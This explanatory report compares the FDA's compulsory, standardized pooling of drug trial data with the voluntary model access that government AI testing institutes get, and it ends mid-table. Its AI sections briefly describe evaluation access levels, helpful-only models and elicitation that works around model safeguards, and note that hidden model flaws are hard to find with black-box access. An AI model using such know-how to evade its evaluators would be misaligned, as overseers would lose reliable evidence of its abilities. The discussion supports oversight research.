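# Compulsory drug trial data and voluntary AI model access: what each lets a government learn across companies

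## What it means to pool evidence across companies

Pooling means combining evidence from several companies' products to learn something that no single company's evidence shows. Drug regulators pool clinical trials to detect harms too rare to show up in any one trial. A government may want to pool evidence about artificial intelligence in the same way, to learn whether models from several developers (the companies that train and release them) share a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard.

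In the United States, the law requires a company to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed trial data before the agency decides whether the company may sell a drug. The institutes that test AI models for governments, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), instead work with whatever access each developer agrees to give.

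### A small example

Suppose five companies each sell a different drug of the same type. Each runs a trial in which 1,000 people take its drug and 1,000 others, the controls, take a dummy pill. In every trial, 2 people on the drug and 1 control have a stroke. The stroke rate is twice as high on the drug, but no company can conclude much from three strokes. If the drug were harmless, two or more of the three strokes would still occur in the drug group half the time, just as three coin tosses give two or more heads half the time.

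The five trials together recorded 10 strokes among patients given the drugs and 5 in the comparison groups. If this type of drug were harmless, a split at least that unfavourable would occur only about 15% of the time.

| | Strokes on the drug | Strokes among controls | Ratio of risks | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.2 to 22 |
| Five companies | 10 in 5,000 | 5 in 5,000 | 2 | 0.7 to 5.8 |

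The interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, calculated with a standard approximation that is crude for so few events. Pooling has narrowed it a great deal, but it still includes 1, which would mean no extra risk. It would take about a dozen such companies, with 24 strokes against 12 in total, to raise the lower end to 1.

Statisticians call this kind of combination a meta-analysis. FDA's *Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Clinical Trials* (2018), a guidance document that FDA still listed as a draft in March 2026, explains why a single trial is often not enough to detect a drug's harms. Companies usually choose the size of a trial to show that the drug works. Most serious harms from drugs are either rare or, like heart attacks and cancers, only slightly more frequent than they would be without the drug, so a trial of that size can easily miss them.

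### What a pool needs

In 2006 FDA presented its outside advisers with a pool of antidepressant trials, a real case that is more complicated than the five-drug example. An earlier analysis had linked antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children, and the advisers wanted to know whether the same was true in adults. FDA asked all nine manufacturers for their records from placebo-controlled trials and obtained usable records for 372 trials.

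Across all adults, the drugs showed no significant effect on suicidal events. Among people aged 18 to 24, 47 of 3,810 on an antidepressant had a suicidal event, against 21 of 2,604 on placebo. The odds ratio (for rare events, nearly the same as the ratio of risks) was 1.55, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.70, so this result alone was inconclusive. But the ratio fell steadily with age, from 2.22 in children to 0.39 in people aged 65 and over. FDA had the manufacturers extend the boxed warning on the label to young adults, and says it based that decision on the age pattern, not on statistical significance alone.

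A pool like this needs all the relevant cases, comparable measurements, enough detail about each case, and leave to combine what rival companies hold.

Coverage is the share of all relevant products, versions and tests that the pool contains. In a variant of the invented example, one company saw 6 strokes against 1 and the other four each saw 1 against 1. The totals are still 10 against 5. If the first company withholds its trial, the totals fall to 4 against 4 and the pool no longer shows the risk. Gaps can also make a risk appear where there is none. A published meta-analysis of 17 trials linked the lung drug tiotropium and a related drug to heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. FDA's advisers objected, among other things, that its selection of studies reporting an increase could have biased the result. They voted 11 to 1 that a four-year trial of 5,992 patients, which did not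 support the link, had settled the concern.

FDA prefers a small set of good trials to a larger set that includes poor ones, provided that the analysts set the rules for inclusion before they look at the results. The analysts still need to know about every trial, including those the rules exclude.

In the altered example, 10 strokes against 5 could mean either five slightly dangerous drugs or one very dangerous drug and four harmless ones. Heterogeneity means that the quantity being measured differs between companies' products by more than chance would explain. The FDA expects some heterogeneity in any meta-analysis and advises analysts to plan for it by grouping similar trials or using a statistical model that lets the effect vary across trials. Sometimes the trials differ so much that no combined figure makes sense.

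Measurements are comparable when an outcome, such as stroke, is defined the same way everywhere. The antidepressant trials had not recorded suicidal events systematically, so FDA gave the manufacturers a common procedure for searching their side-effect reports and summarizing each possible event. Qualified staff who did not know which treatment each patient had received then sorted the summaries into fixed categories, such as attempted suicide and suicidal thoughts. Without that work, an apparent difference between two companies' drugs might have reflected only how their doctors filled in forms.

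How much detail the pooled data need depends on the question. Record-level data, also called patient-level or subject-level data in trials, have one entry per patient, event or test run, while summaries give only totals and averages. With patient records, an analyst can check whether an event happened while the patient was taking the drug, account for differences in trial length, and look at groups such as young adults. FDA generally ranks meta-analyses of summaries below those of patient-level data, but it accepts that summaries may be enough for outcomes that leave little to judgment, such as death.

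Adding up patients across trials can also mislead. In a hypothetical FDA example, drugs A and B carry the same risk as each other in each of four trials. The risk is 1% in three trials and 16.7% in the other, where 1,200 patients took drug A and 300 took drug B. Adding up all the patients makes drug A look about twice as dangerous, 12.8% against 6.2%, because a larger share of its patients were in the high-risk trial. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the drugs within each trial and then combining the comparisons, which requires at least separate totals for every trial.

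Permission to combine data across companies is easy to overlook because a drug regulator already has it. The FDA can start a meta-analysis from study data that individual companies and outside researchers may be unable to see. AI developers worry about evaluators being in the same position. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

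### Trials, models and the bodies that examine them

In a clinical trial, researchers give volunteers a treatment and record what happens to them. In a randomized controlled trial, they assign volunteers at random to get either the drug or the comparison, so a difference between the groups that is larger than chance would explain is probably due to the drug. A company that wants permission to sell a drug submits a drug application to FDA, which can refuse it. The trial results are the most important part of the application.

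An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on text and other data. A model version is the model as it stands at one point in time. Versions matter because developers keep changing their products, whereas a pill does not change in the same way between the trial and the pharmacy. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that evaluators will have tested something too different from what the public gets.

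A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods UK AISI used in roughly its first year. In some tests, the model answers a set of questions and software marks the answers. In others, the model uses tools to work through a long task, such as breaking into a practice computer system to find hidden text. Experts also probe models by hand. The method closest to a clinical trial is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with AI help and with existing tools such as internet search. AISI found such studies too slow to cover every area of concern.

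A drug company that wants more data must recruit more patients, whereas a tester with enough time and access can run the same AI model on the same task a thousand times. A precise figure for one developer's model may therefore require no data from other developers. But a thousand runs on each of five models are still evidence about only five models, so the sample size for judging whether a weakness is common across the industry is five. Drug statisticians face the same problem when they study a class of drugs, and FDA describes statistical models that separate the variation between drugs from the variation between trials of one drug. For AI, then, pooling is likely to help mainly by showing how widely a risk extends and what the affected models have in common.

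The institutes that run these tests do not license models. AISI judged the science too young to certify that a system is safe, and described its evaluations as a snapshot of a system's abilities and vulnerabilities. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for voluntary access to models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

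CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Kinds of access to a model

How much a tester can learn from a model depends partly on how much of it the tester can see. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends the model requests and sees only its responses. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text, and may let the tester train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the tester see and alter the whole model, including the internal signals that guide training.

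Black-box access can also include the model's chain of thought and a helpful-only version of the model, both of which make a large difference to testers. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It can help a tester tell whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it refused. A helpful-only model is one the developer has trained or set not to refuse requests. Testers use it to measure what the model can do, since they can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them.

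Elicitation means prompting, equipping or further training a model so that a test shows its full ability. The tester may reword the task, supply tools such as internet access, or find a way around the safeguards. AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much of a model's ability as a well-motivated outsider might.

Weak elicitation is especially damaging when results are pooled. If five developers' models can all help with some dangerous task, but testers bring out the ability in only two, the pooled results will show two risky models and three safe ones. The difference comes from the testing but looks like heterogeneity among the models, and better statistics applied to the same results would not reveal the mistake. A drug trial can also miss events if nobody looks for them, but whether a patient has a stroke does not depend on the investigators' skill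 at eliciting one.

### The missing piece that costs most

Drug regulators have record-level data, common formats and the power to compel disclosure, all of which the testing institutes lack or have only in part. The institutes also face limits specific to their work. They have limited time, limited depth of access to models, limited information about training, and limited sight of internal evaluations, which are the tests a developer runs on its own model, whether or not it publishes the results. Which of these seven gaps most restricts what the institutes can learn about risks that several developers' models share?

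The answer is not obvious, because the seven serve different purposes. Compulsion mainly affects coverage. Common formats make results comparable, and records let an analyst check and regroup them. Time and depth of access affect whether a test finds an ability the model has. Training information may help explain why several models have the same fault, and internal evaluations may provide results that outsiders never obtained.

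More information cannot always make up for limited model access or too little time. Charnock and colleagues argue that some hidden flaws remain very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the full training data, and that extra information is much less useful when the evaluator has no time to read it. A law requiring every developer to submit its test results would give a government complete coverage of those results, but it would not make shallow tests more thorough.

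## Getting the data: what drug companies must give the FDA

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first file a new drug application (NDA). eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, section 314.50 of the federal drug regulations, lists what the application must contain. The company must report every study of the drug that it sponsored and anything else it has learned, from any source, that bears on whether the FDA should approve the drug.

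The company must include even results it might prefer to leave out. If it stopped a controlled trial early or never analysed one in detail, it must still send the protocol (the trial's written plan) and a short description of the results. It must also send relevant information from foreign trials, trials of the drug for other uses, and unpublished papers. In the earlier example of five companies and a possible stroke risk, the company that saw 6 strokes against 1 would have to include that trial.

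### Records of individual patients

Case report tabulations are the part of the application that matters most for pooling. These tables contain record-level data on each patient in each study. The company must supply them for its earliest trials in people and for the controlled trials that test whether the drug works. For its other clinical studies, it must supply tables of the safety data. It may leave out tables that FDA has agreed in advance are irrelevant to the review, but FDA can ask for them later if something unforeseen comes up.

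An adverse event is any medical problem a patient has during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it. If a patient died during a study or left it because of an adverse event, the company must also send the case report form, on which the trial staff recorded that patient's data. The rule covers patients who took a placebo or a comparison drug, and applies even when nobody believes the drug caused the death or adverse event. FDA can waive the rule for a particular study. The forms give a reviewer more detail than a brief entry in a table, which helps when the entry could describe two different conditions.

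The company must also write two integrated summaries of the evidence from all its studies, one on effectiveness and one on safety. Both must present results by sex, age and race. The safety summary also draws on animal studies and population studies of related drugs. The company updates it four months after filing, again if it resubmits an application that FDA has declined to approve, and at any other time FDA asks.

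Each company combines its own evidence in its application, and the FDA also holds the equivalent files from its rivals. The eCFR rules let a company refer to a rival's files only with that rival's signed permission.

FDA also receives a full account of what the drug contains and how the company makes it. On request, the company must send four samples of the product, each large enough for FDA's laboratories to run every test in the application three times. Those tests check that the product matches its chemical specification. They do not repeat the clinical trials, so FDA relies on the companies' own trials for evidence of how a drug affects patients, but it sees those trials in detail. The AI testing institutes, by contrast, run their own tests and see little of what developers found in theirs.

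A company does not have to send all this until it applies to sell the drug. If it abandons the drug after disappointing trials, it never files an NDA, and the FDA never receives the complete set of tables. If companies dropped the most harmful drugs of one type before applying, pooled data on the remaining drugs would make that type look safer than it is.

FDA learns something about a drug during testing, even if the company later abandons it. A company needs an investigational new drug application, or IND, to test an unapproved drug in people, and it must send FDA reports of certain adverse events during the trials. Since April 2026, companies developing drugs for sale have had to send reports on individual patients in a standard electronic format, according to FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026). FDA received more than 50,000 reports in that format in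 2025, before it became compulsory. These reports do not show how many patients took the drug without an adverse event, so an analyst cannot calculate the rate of adverse events from them alone.

### How standard formats became compulsory

The content rules date from 1985 and still contain a provision that lets companies file on paper. Patient tables can satisfy those rules and still be very hard to combine. One company might record sex as "F" and another as "2", or one might put doses and side effects in the same table when everyone else separates them.

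In 2012 Congress gave FDA the power to fix this by adding section 745A(a) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title, requires drug applications to be "submitted in such electronic format as specified by the Secretary" of Health and Human Services, for whom FDA acts. FDA must first invite public comment on its choice of format, then give companies at least 24 months' notice.

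FDA specifies the formats in guidance documents. Guidance normally contains only recommendations, but FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014) explains that this kind is binding because Congress expressly authorized the agency to set the formats that way. FDA can therefore change the required formats without a new law.

The agency issued its first final guidance on standardized study data on December 18, 2014. The current version, FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions In Electronic Format* (2021), gives these starting dates:

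| Type of application | Studies that must use the standards |
| --- | --- |
| Applications to sell new drugs, generic drugs and certain biological products | Those starting 24 months after the first guidance, from December 18, 2016 |
| Certain investigational applications, for products the company intends to sell | Those starting 36 months after it, from December 18, 2017 |

The FDA often writes the same dates as "after December 17". For this purpose, a clinical study starts on the day the first person to enrol gives informed consent. The rule exempts investigational applications for products that nobody intends to sell, such as applications that individual researchers file for their own trials.

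Companies do not have to convert data from studies that began before the first deadline (FDA, 2016). Data from a trial that began in early 2016 can therefore support an application filed years later without being in the standard format. Anyone pooling trials of a long-established type of drug will probably have to reorganize some of the data by hand, as FDA did when it combined the antidepressant trials in 2006, before any of these requirements existed.

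The standards also keep changing. FDA publishes a Data Standards Catalog that lists the versions it accepts. It gives companies at least a year's notice before a new version becomes compulsory, or two years for an entirely new standard. The notice period starts on the March 15 after FDA's announcement. If FDA had announced a new version on May 6, 2025, the period would have started on March 15, 2026, and only studies starting after March 15, 2027 would have had to use it. Until then, companies could choose between the versions in the catalog.

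The FDA sometimes decides against a change. Companies now submit their data tables in an established file type called SAS transport. In 2025 the FDA and industry volunteers tested a newer one, Dataset-JSON, using data from five clinical and three nonclinical studies. The FDA concluded that Dataset-JSON was no better than the existing process and that adopting it too early could slow reviewers down.

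### What each standard does

FDA developed the main standards together with the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a nonprofit organization, and others. FDA's *Study Data for Submission to CDER and CBER* describes the role of each CDISC standard. (CDER and CBER are the agency's centres for drugs and for biological products.) Companies use these together with shared vocabularies:

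| Standard | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| SDTM (Study Data Tabulation Model) | Sorts the data collected on patients into tables by topic, with the same table and column names in every study |
| ADaM (Analysis Data Model) | Arranges data for statistical analysis and adds calculated values, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure |
| SEND (Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data) | Does for animal studies what SDTM does for human ones |
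| Define-XML | Provides a codebook, readable by software, that describes the tables and columns and explains how the company calculated any derived values |
| Controlled terminology | Supplies fixed lists of permitted entries, for example for sex or units of measurement |
| MedDRA (Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities) | Gives the same adverse event the same name in every trial |

SDTM and ADaM overlap on purpose. If a company reports that 9% of patients had nausea, a reviewer can find those patients in the ADaM tables, trace them to the SDTM tables and see what the trial staff recorded. The Define-XML file helps the reviewer follow the steps between the two sets of tables. A reviewer who disagrees with one of the company's choices can recalculate the figure from the SDTM data.

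Outside organizations maintain the vocabularies. The FDA does not count a company's own list of terms as controlled terminology, though some of the official lists let companies add entries.

MedDRA groups medical terms into five levels. The lowest level is a very large set of specific phrases close to what doctors and patients say. Each phrase belongs to a preferred term, which stands for a single medical concept, such as nausea. Preferred terms are grouped into three broader levels, ending in classes such as "gastrointestinal disorders". An analyst can therefore count nausea alone or all stomach and bowel problems together. Some harms need a tailored group because the relevant terms are in different parts of the dictionary. A search for possible heart attacks, for instance, might include both diagnoses of heart attack and abnormal blood tests that suggest one.

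### Two reports of nausea

Suppose companies A and B are testing different drugs of the same type. A patient in company A's trial tells her doctor that she "felt sick" three days after her first dose. A patient in company B's trial reports feeling "queasy" 11 days after his. The doctors write down those words, and each company then has someone trained in MedDRA assign a term to them.

Three SDTM tables hold most of what an analyst needs. Demographics has one row per patient, exposure records the doses each patient received, and adverse events has a row for each problem. The tables have many more columns than this, but these are the important ones here:

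| SDTM table | Column | Meaning | Company A's patient | Company B's patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographics | USUBJID | Unique patient number | A1-014 | B7-207 |
| Demographics | ARM | Planned treatment group | Drug A | Drug B |
| Exposure | EXTRT | Treatment received | Drug A | Drug B |
| Exposure | EXDOSE | Amount per dose | 10 (mg) | 40 (mg) |
| Exposure | EXSTDTC | Start of treatment | 2025-03-03 | 2025-06-09 |
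| Adverse events | AETERM | Words the doctor recorded | Felt sick | Queasy |
| Adverse events | AEDECOD | MedDRA preferred term | Nausea | Nausea |
| Adverse events | AESTDTC | Start of the event | 2025-03-06 | 2025-06-20 |

The patient number appears in all three tables, so software can use it to join them. The demographics table gives the patient's assigned treatment group. The exposure table shows whether the patient received the wrong treatment or stopped early. The dates in the exposure and adverse event tables show whether the patient felt ill before or after starting treatment.

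Because both companies use the same column names, one program can read both sets of files and produce a combined table:

| Trial | Patient | Treatment | Recorded words | Preferred term | Day of treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | A1-014 | Drug A, 10 mg | Felt sick | Nausea | 4 |
| B7 | B7-207 | Drug B, 40 mg | Queasy | Nausea | 12 |

The day of the first dose counts as day 1, so an event three days later falls on day 4. A search of the preferred terms for "nausea" finds both patients, even though their doctors didn't use that word.

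To calculate the rate of nausea in each group, the analyst counts the patients with at least one row marked "Nausea", rather than the rows themselves, because one patient may have felt ill several times. The analyst then divides by the number of patients in the group who took the treatment, including those with no adverse events, who appear only in the other two tables. The analyst can compare the drug and placebo rates within each trial, then combine those comparisons across companies.

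Coding with the dictionary still takes some judgment. "Felt sick" can mean nausea or feeling generally unwell, for which MedDRA has a separate term, malaise. A careful coder would ask the doctor which the patient meant. If the patient meant nausea but company A's coder guessed malaise, the combined table would be missing a case of nausea, even though every file was in the correct format. SDTM keeps the original words beside the preferred term, so FDA can look for such cases and recode them.

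### What happens if a company does not comply

Since September 15, 2021, FDA's software has checked study data on arrival and rejected submissions with certain serious errors. The agency announced the date in the Federal Register's *Electronic Study Data Submission; Data Standards; Technical Rejection Criteria for Study Data* (2021). The checks are fairly basic. As Crandall (2021), in *FDA Study Data Technical Rejection Update*, explained to industry programmers, the software looks for four main things:

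- a file that gives the study's start date, which determines whether the standards apply
- the demographics table and codebook for SDTM data, and the equivalent files for ADaM and SEND
- correct labels on those files
- a link between every file and the study it belongs to

The company receives a notice that lists each error. In the first six weeks or so, FDA's drug centre rejected 100 submissions.

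Many companies made these mistakes when the only consequence was a warning. In the two weeks before rejections began, 43.1% of submissions with study data in the relevant sections had errors, according to FDA (2022) figures for its drug centre. Six months later the share was 11.4%. The threat of rejection probably explains much of the fall, though FDA had also given companies worksheets and software instructions to help them comply. The fall was uneven, with the rate jumping back to 36.7% for two weeks in November. The most common problem was a missing or faulty start-date file, mostly because companies had left it out for animal studies.

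These checks cannot detect an error such as coding nausea as malaise. The FDA also did not apply the start-date, labelling and required-table checks to human data in commercial investigational applications, so the software applied its strictest checks to human data only when a company asked to sell the drug.

Even after an application passes, FDA may refuse to file it (decline to begin a full review) if the study data do not conform to the standards in its catalog. The agency will not grant a waiver for data that follow none of its supported standards, but it may let a company use an older version of one. During the review, FDA can ask for more patient tables and forms. If the company takes more than 30 days to provide them, FDA may treat them as a major amendment and extend the review.

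FDA's ultimate sanction is to refuse approval, without which the company cannot sell the drug. Even a short delay is expensive, because the company has already paid for the trials and earns nothing until the drug is on the market. FDA loses some of that leverage after approval, but a company that wants to add a new use for the drug usually has to file a supplement, and the content rules apply to that too. The AI testing institutes have no power to withhold approval, so a law that placed the same duty on AI developers would need some other penalty or its own licensing requirement.

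Companies appear to take the FDA's format requirements seriously. According to the agency, its drug centre received 429,879 submissions of all kinds in the year to September 2025. Where the law required the standard electronic structure for an application, compliance was nearly 100%. But that structure is roughly a set of folders, so the compliance rate is weak evidence of the quality of the tables inside.

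### What the formats leave unsettled

Two trials can be hard to compare even when both sets of files follow every standard. In the nausea example, company A gives 10 mg of its drug and company B gives 40 mg of a different one. The exposure table records both amounts accurately, but the analyst has to make a medical judgment about whether they are equivalent before deciding whether a difference in nausea comes from the drugs or the doses.

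Comparing trials of different lengths also requires a date for each adverse event. Suppose 1,000 patients take drug A for 12 weeks and 90 of them have nausea, while 1,000 take drug B for 24 weeks and 120 have nausea. Going by these totals, drug B looks worse, at 12% against 9%. But if the adverse event table shows that only 70 of the patients on drug B had nausea in the first 12 weeks, the rate over that period is 7% for drug B and 9% for drug A. (A real analysis would also compare each drug with its placebo group.)

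Differences in visit schedules are harder to correct for, because an analyst can see the visit dates in the data but cannot recover symptoms that nobody recorded. If company A's staff ask patients about side effects every week and company B's ask once a month, company B's patients may forget mild nausea before anyone asks. Company B's records will then show less nausea even if the two drugs cause the same amount.

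Companies may also define an outcome differently. One trial might count a stroke only if a brain scan confirms it, while another might accept the treating doctor's diagnosis. Both outcomes would appear as "stroke" in the same column. CDISC has tried to reduce such differences with guides for particular diseases. The revision history in FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) shows that the agency began adding sections on these guides in 2016, starting with chronic hepatitis C and dyslipidemia (abnormal levels of fats in the blood). FDA also reviews standard layouts for the questionnaires that trials use to measure outcomes such as pain or mood, and it assessed nine layouts or related documents in 2025. A common layout makes answers to the same questionnaire easier to combine, but it doesn't help much when companies use different questionnaires.

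Finally, companies can interpret the standards differently. One might count an adverse event as occurring during treatment if it began within seven days of the last dose, while another might allow 30 days. Each would store the result in its ADaM tables and could explain its rule in the codebook. An analyst who added up the two companies' results without reading the codebooks would be mixing events counted under different rules. The analyst can use the SDTM dates to apply one rule to both trials.

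The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026) gives detailed advice on such matters, but unlike the guidance on formats, it is not binding. The agency has issued more than 35 versions since 2014. The March 2021 version, for example, clarified how companies should use the adverse event tables and which units to use for laboratory results. An analyst pooling trials from different years therefore has to check which advice each company was following.

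MedDRA also changes, and a phrase may move from one preferred term to another between versions. When pooled trials used different versions, the analyst can recode all the doctors' original words with a single version. This is slow for thousands of events, and it still depends on clear records of what the patients felt.

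## Testing the drug model: what compulsion, patient records and formats each add

The FDA can compel companies to hand over evidence, it receives individual patient records, and those records now arrive in common formats. It gained these advantages at different times, and others who pool data from trials have worked without some of them. Their experience gives a rough idea of how much each advantage matters.

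### Compulsion: the trials that journals left out

Researchers outside a drug regulator usually learn about trials from medical journals, but companies choose which trials to write up and editors choose which articles to print. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) examined the FDA's written reviews of 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. For each trial in the reviews, they searched for a matching journal article and compared the two sets of results.

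They used results for whole trials, without patient records, and the companies had run the trials long before the CDISC formats became compulsory. The comparison therefore nearly isolates the effect of compulsion.

The FDA had data from 74 trials with 12,564 patients. It considered a trial positive if the drug clearly beat placebo on the outcome the company had chosen in advance.

| The FDA's judgment | Journal article agreed | Journal article presented the trial as positive | No article | Total |
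| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 37 | (same) | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Someone who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of all the trials were positive. The 23 trials missing from the articles had 3,449 patients.

The selection also made the drugs look stronger. Depression trials score each patient's symptoms on a scale. The effect size is the difference between the average improvement on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. In The Carlat Report's interview *Understanding antidepressant research*, Turner said the overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. If the standard deviation were 8 points, the drugs would beat placebo by about 2.5 points according to the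 FDA's data and 3.3 according to the journals. Each drug still did better than placebo when the researchers combined all its FDA trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit.

Turner and colleagues found that the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs, which is a serious problem for anyone comparing companies' products. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the same data, journals had published every trial of fluoxetine but only 40% of the trials of sertraline and a third of those of bupropion. A ranking of the drugs based on journal articles would have partly reflected how much their manufacturers published.

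Fluoxetine's effect was about 11% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, even though all of its trials were published. Some articles reported only certain analyses, or gave results that differed from the FDA's. A list of trials is not enough to detect this, but the FDA also had the companies' original plans, so its reviewers could see when an article had switched to a more favorable outcome.

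A funnel plot, a standard check for missing trials, shows each trial's result against its size. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, the remaining small trials will tend to show unusually large benefits, and the plot will look lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias* found no lopsidedness by eye for any of the 12 drugs. An analyst with only the published trials could have run this check and wrongly concluded that none were missing.

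Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Of the other 15, journals reported seven accurately and two as positive, and six were not published. The share of unfavourable trials reported accurately was therefore 47%, up from about a tenth for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, a gap of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

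New rules may explain some of the improvement. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that were not publicly registered at the outset, and a 2007 US law made companies register many trials and post the results. But the update covered only four drugs, and it cannot separate the effect of those rules from differences between the companies.

The gap was smaller still for drugs used to treat schizophrenia. In *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012) found that 4 of 24 trials had not been published in journals, and that the effect size was 0.44 in the FDA's data and 0.47 in the journals. Nobody could have known in advance that the gap would be so much smaller than for antidepressants, so an analyst cannot correct for selective publication by taking a quarter off every published result.

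All three comparisons measured how well drugs worked. A missing trial can hide a harm just as easily, as in the invented example of the company that withheld its stroke data, but the comparisons did not measure how often that happens.

### Europe: patient records in the wrong form

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new medicines for the whole European Union. Companies have long been compelled to send it a full dossier on their trials, but it has not routinely had patient data that its staff can analyse.

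According to EMA, every submission it receives already includes individual patient data, but as PDFs. A reviewer can look up one patient and read that he had nausea on day 12, but to count the women over 65 who had nausea in their first month, the reviewer would first have to extract thousands of lines of text and rebuild the table. For pooling, the PDFs are not much better than totals alone.

EMA's medicines committee can legally demand the data in a form that software can analyse, but it does not receive them by default. Busa, writing for PHUSE, an association of people who work with clinical trial data, notes that the FDA and its Japanese and Chinese counterparts already require analysable files.

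In 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer such files with their applications. EMA planned to include about ten applications, for any type of disease, over two or three years. Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, listed the first ten. Eight were for new marketing authorizations, including two for biosimilars (close copies of existing biological medicines), and two were for changes to medicines already on sale. Four of the ten concerned cancer. By December 2025 the total had reached thirteen, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026).

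The pilot tested three ways assessors could use the data: to check how well a medicine worked and how safe it was, to study how its effects varied with the amount in the blood, and to choose which hospitals to inspect. The last use is possible because a hospital that breaks trial rules may produce odd patterns in its patients' data.

EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, an interim report from 2024, covers the first five applications. In a survey of participants, 83% of respondents saw added value in having the data from the start, and 93% saw added value in using it to choose inspection sites. Respondents reported that deeper analysis revealed things they could not see in summaries, and that assessors could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company. Statistical analysis was most useful for complicated applications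 and for medicines whose benefits did not clearly outweigh their risks.

These percentages come from a survey of 60 people, of whom a little over 60% replied, according to EMA's *Clinical study data pilot* (2024). The respondents included assessors and staff of the companies that had volunteered. The interim report gives their opinions about speed and quality but does not compare similar applications with and without patient data. It is reasonable evidence that assessors found the data useful, but weak evidence of how much time they saved.

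Each team in the pilot analysed one company's application, so the pilot did not test pooling. Respondents mentioned experience across applications mainly as a future benefit, through a knowledge base that would guide later reviews. Europe's regulators must still solve practical problems before they can combine files on a large scale. EMA found that national agencies, whose staff do most of the assessment, had limited knowledge of trial data standards and needed more statistical programmers. The agencies also disagreed about whether to keep the data in one central store or several.

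The files caused less trouble. All the clinical trial data followed the SDTM and ADaM standards, and EMA considered that format adequate for the reviews. Companies that sell medicines worldwide already prepare such files for the FDA, which probably made volunteering easier.

EMA extended the pilot until the end of 2026, and new legislation would make electronic trial data compulsory for most initial applications in the EU-wide procedure, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from an April meeting. Regulators will be free to decide how far to analyse the data. RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) reports that the law enters into force on December 23, 2026. Most of it applies from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026).

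The European Commission had already proposed the requirement when EMA wrote its interim report, so the pilot did not persuade the EU to adopt it. The pilot does show roughly how much volunteers provide. Its thirteen applications in more than three years are plenty for learning how to handle the files, but would be far too few for studying a class of drugs, since EMA recommended more than 100 medicines for approval in 2024 alone.

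### Patient records: the case of rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, is a good test of what patient records add because different analysts pooled many of the same trials with and without them.

In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of rosiglitazone trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had only summary results, from 42 trials with about 27,800 patients. Patients on rosiglitazone had 86 heart attacks, and those in the smaller comparison groups had 72. The odds ratio was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98.

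Nissen and Wolski could do this work partly because of compulsion. Many of the trials had never appeared in a journal, but GlaxoSmithKline had put their results on a public website after settling a lawsuit in which New York State accused it of hiding unfavourable trials of an antidepressant.

With only summary results, the researchers could not tell when each heart attack had happened, so they could not properly allow for patients who left a trial early. With so few events, the result also depended on the statistical method. Other researchers reanalysed the same totals with methods that treated trials with no heart attacks differently, and got smaller ratios that were no longer statistically significant.

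The FDA did its own analysis that year, using patient records from GlaxoSmithKline. It also used 42 trials, but a different set, with 14,237 patients. It left out the large long-term trials, which it looked at separately, and counted a wider range of problems caused by poor blood supply to the heart, including chest pain. About 2.0% of patients on rosiglitazone had such a problem, against 1.5% of the others, for an odds ratio of 1.4.

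| Analysis | Data | Trials | Outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | Summaries | 42 | Heart attack | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
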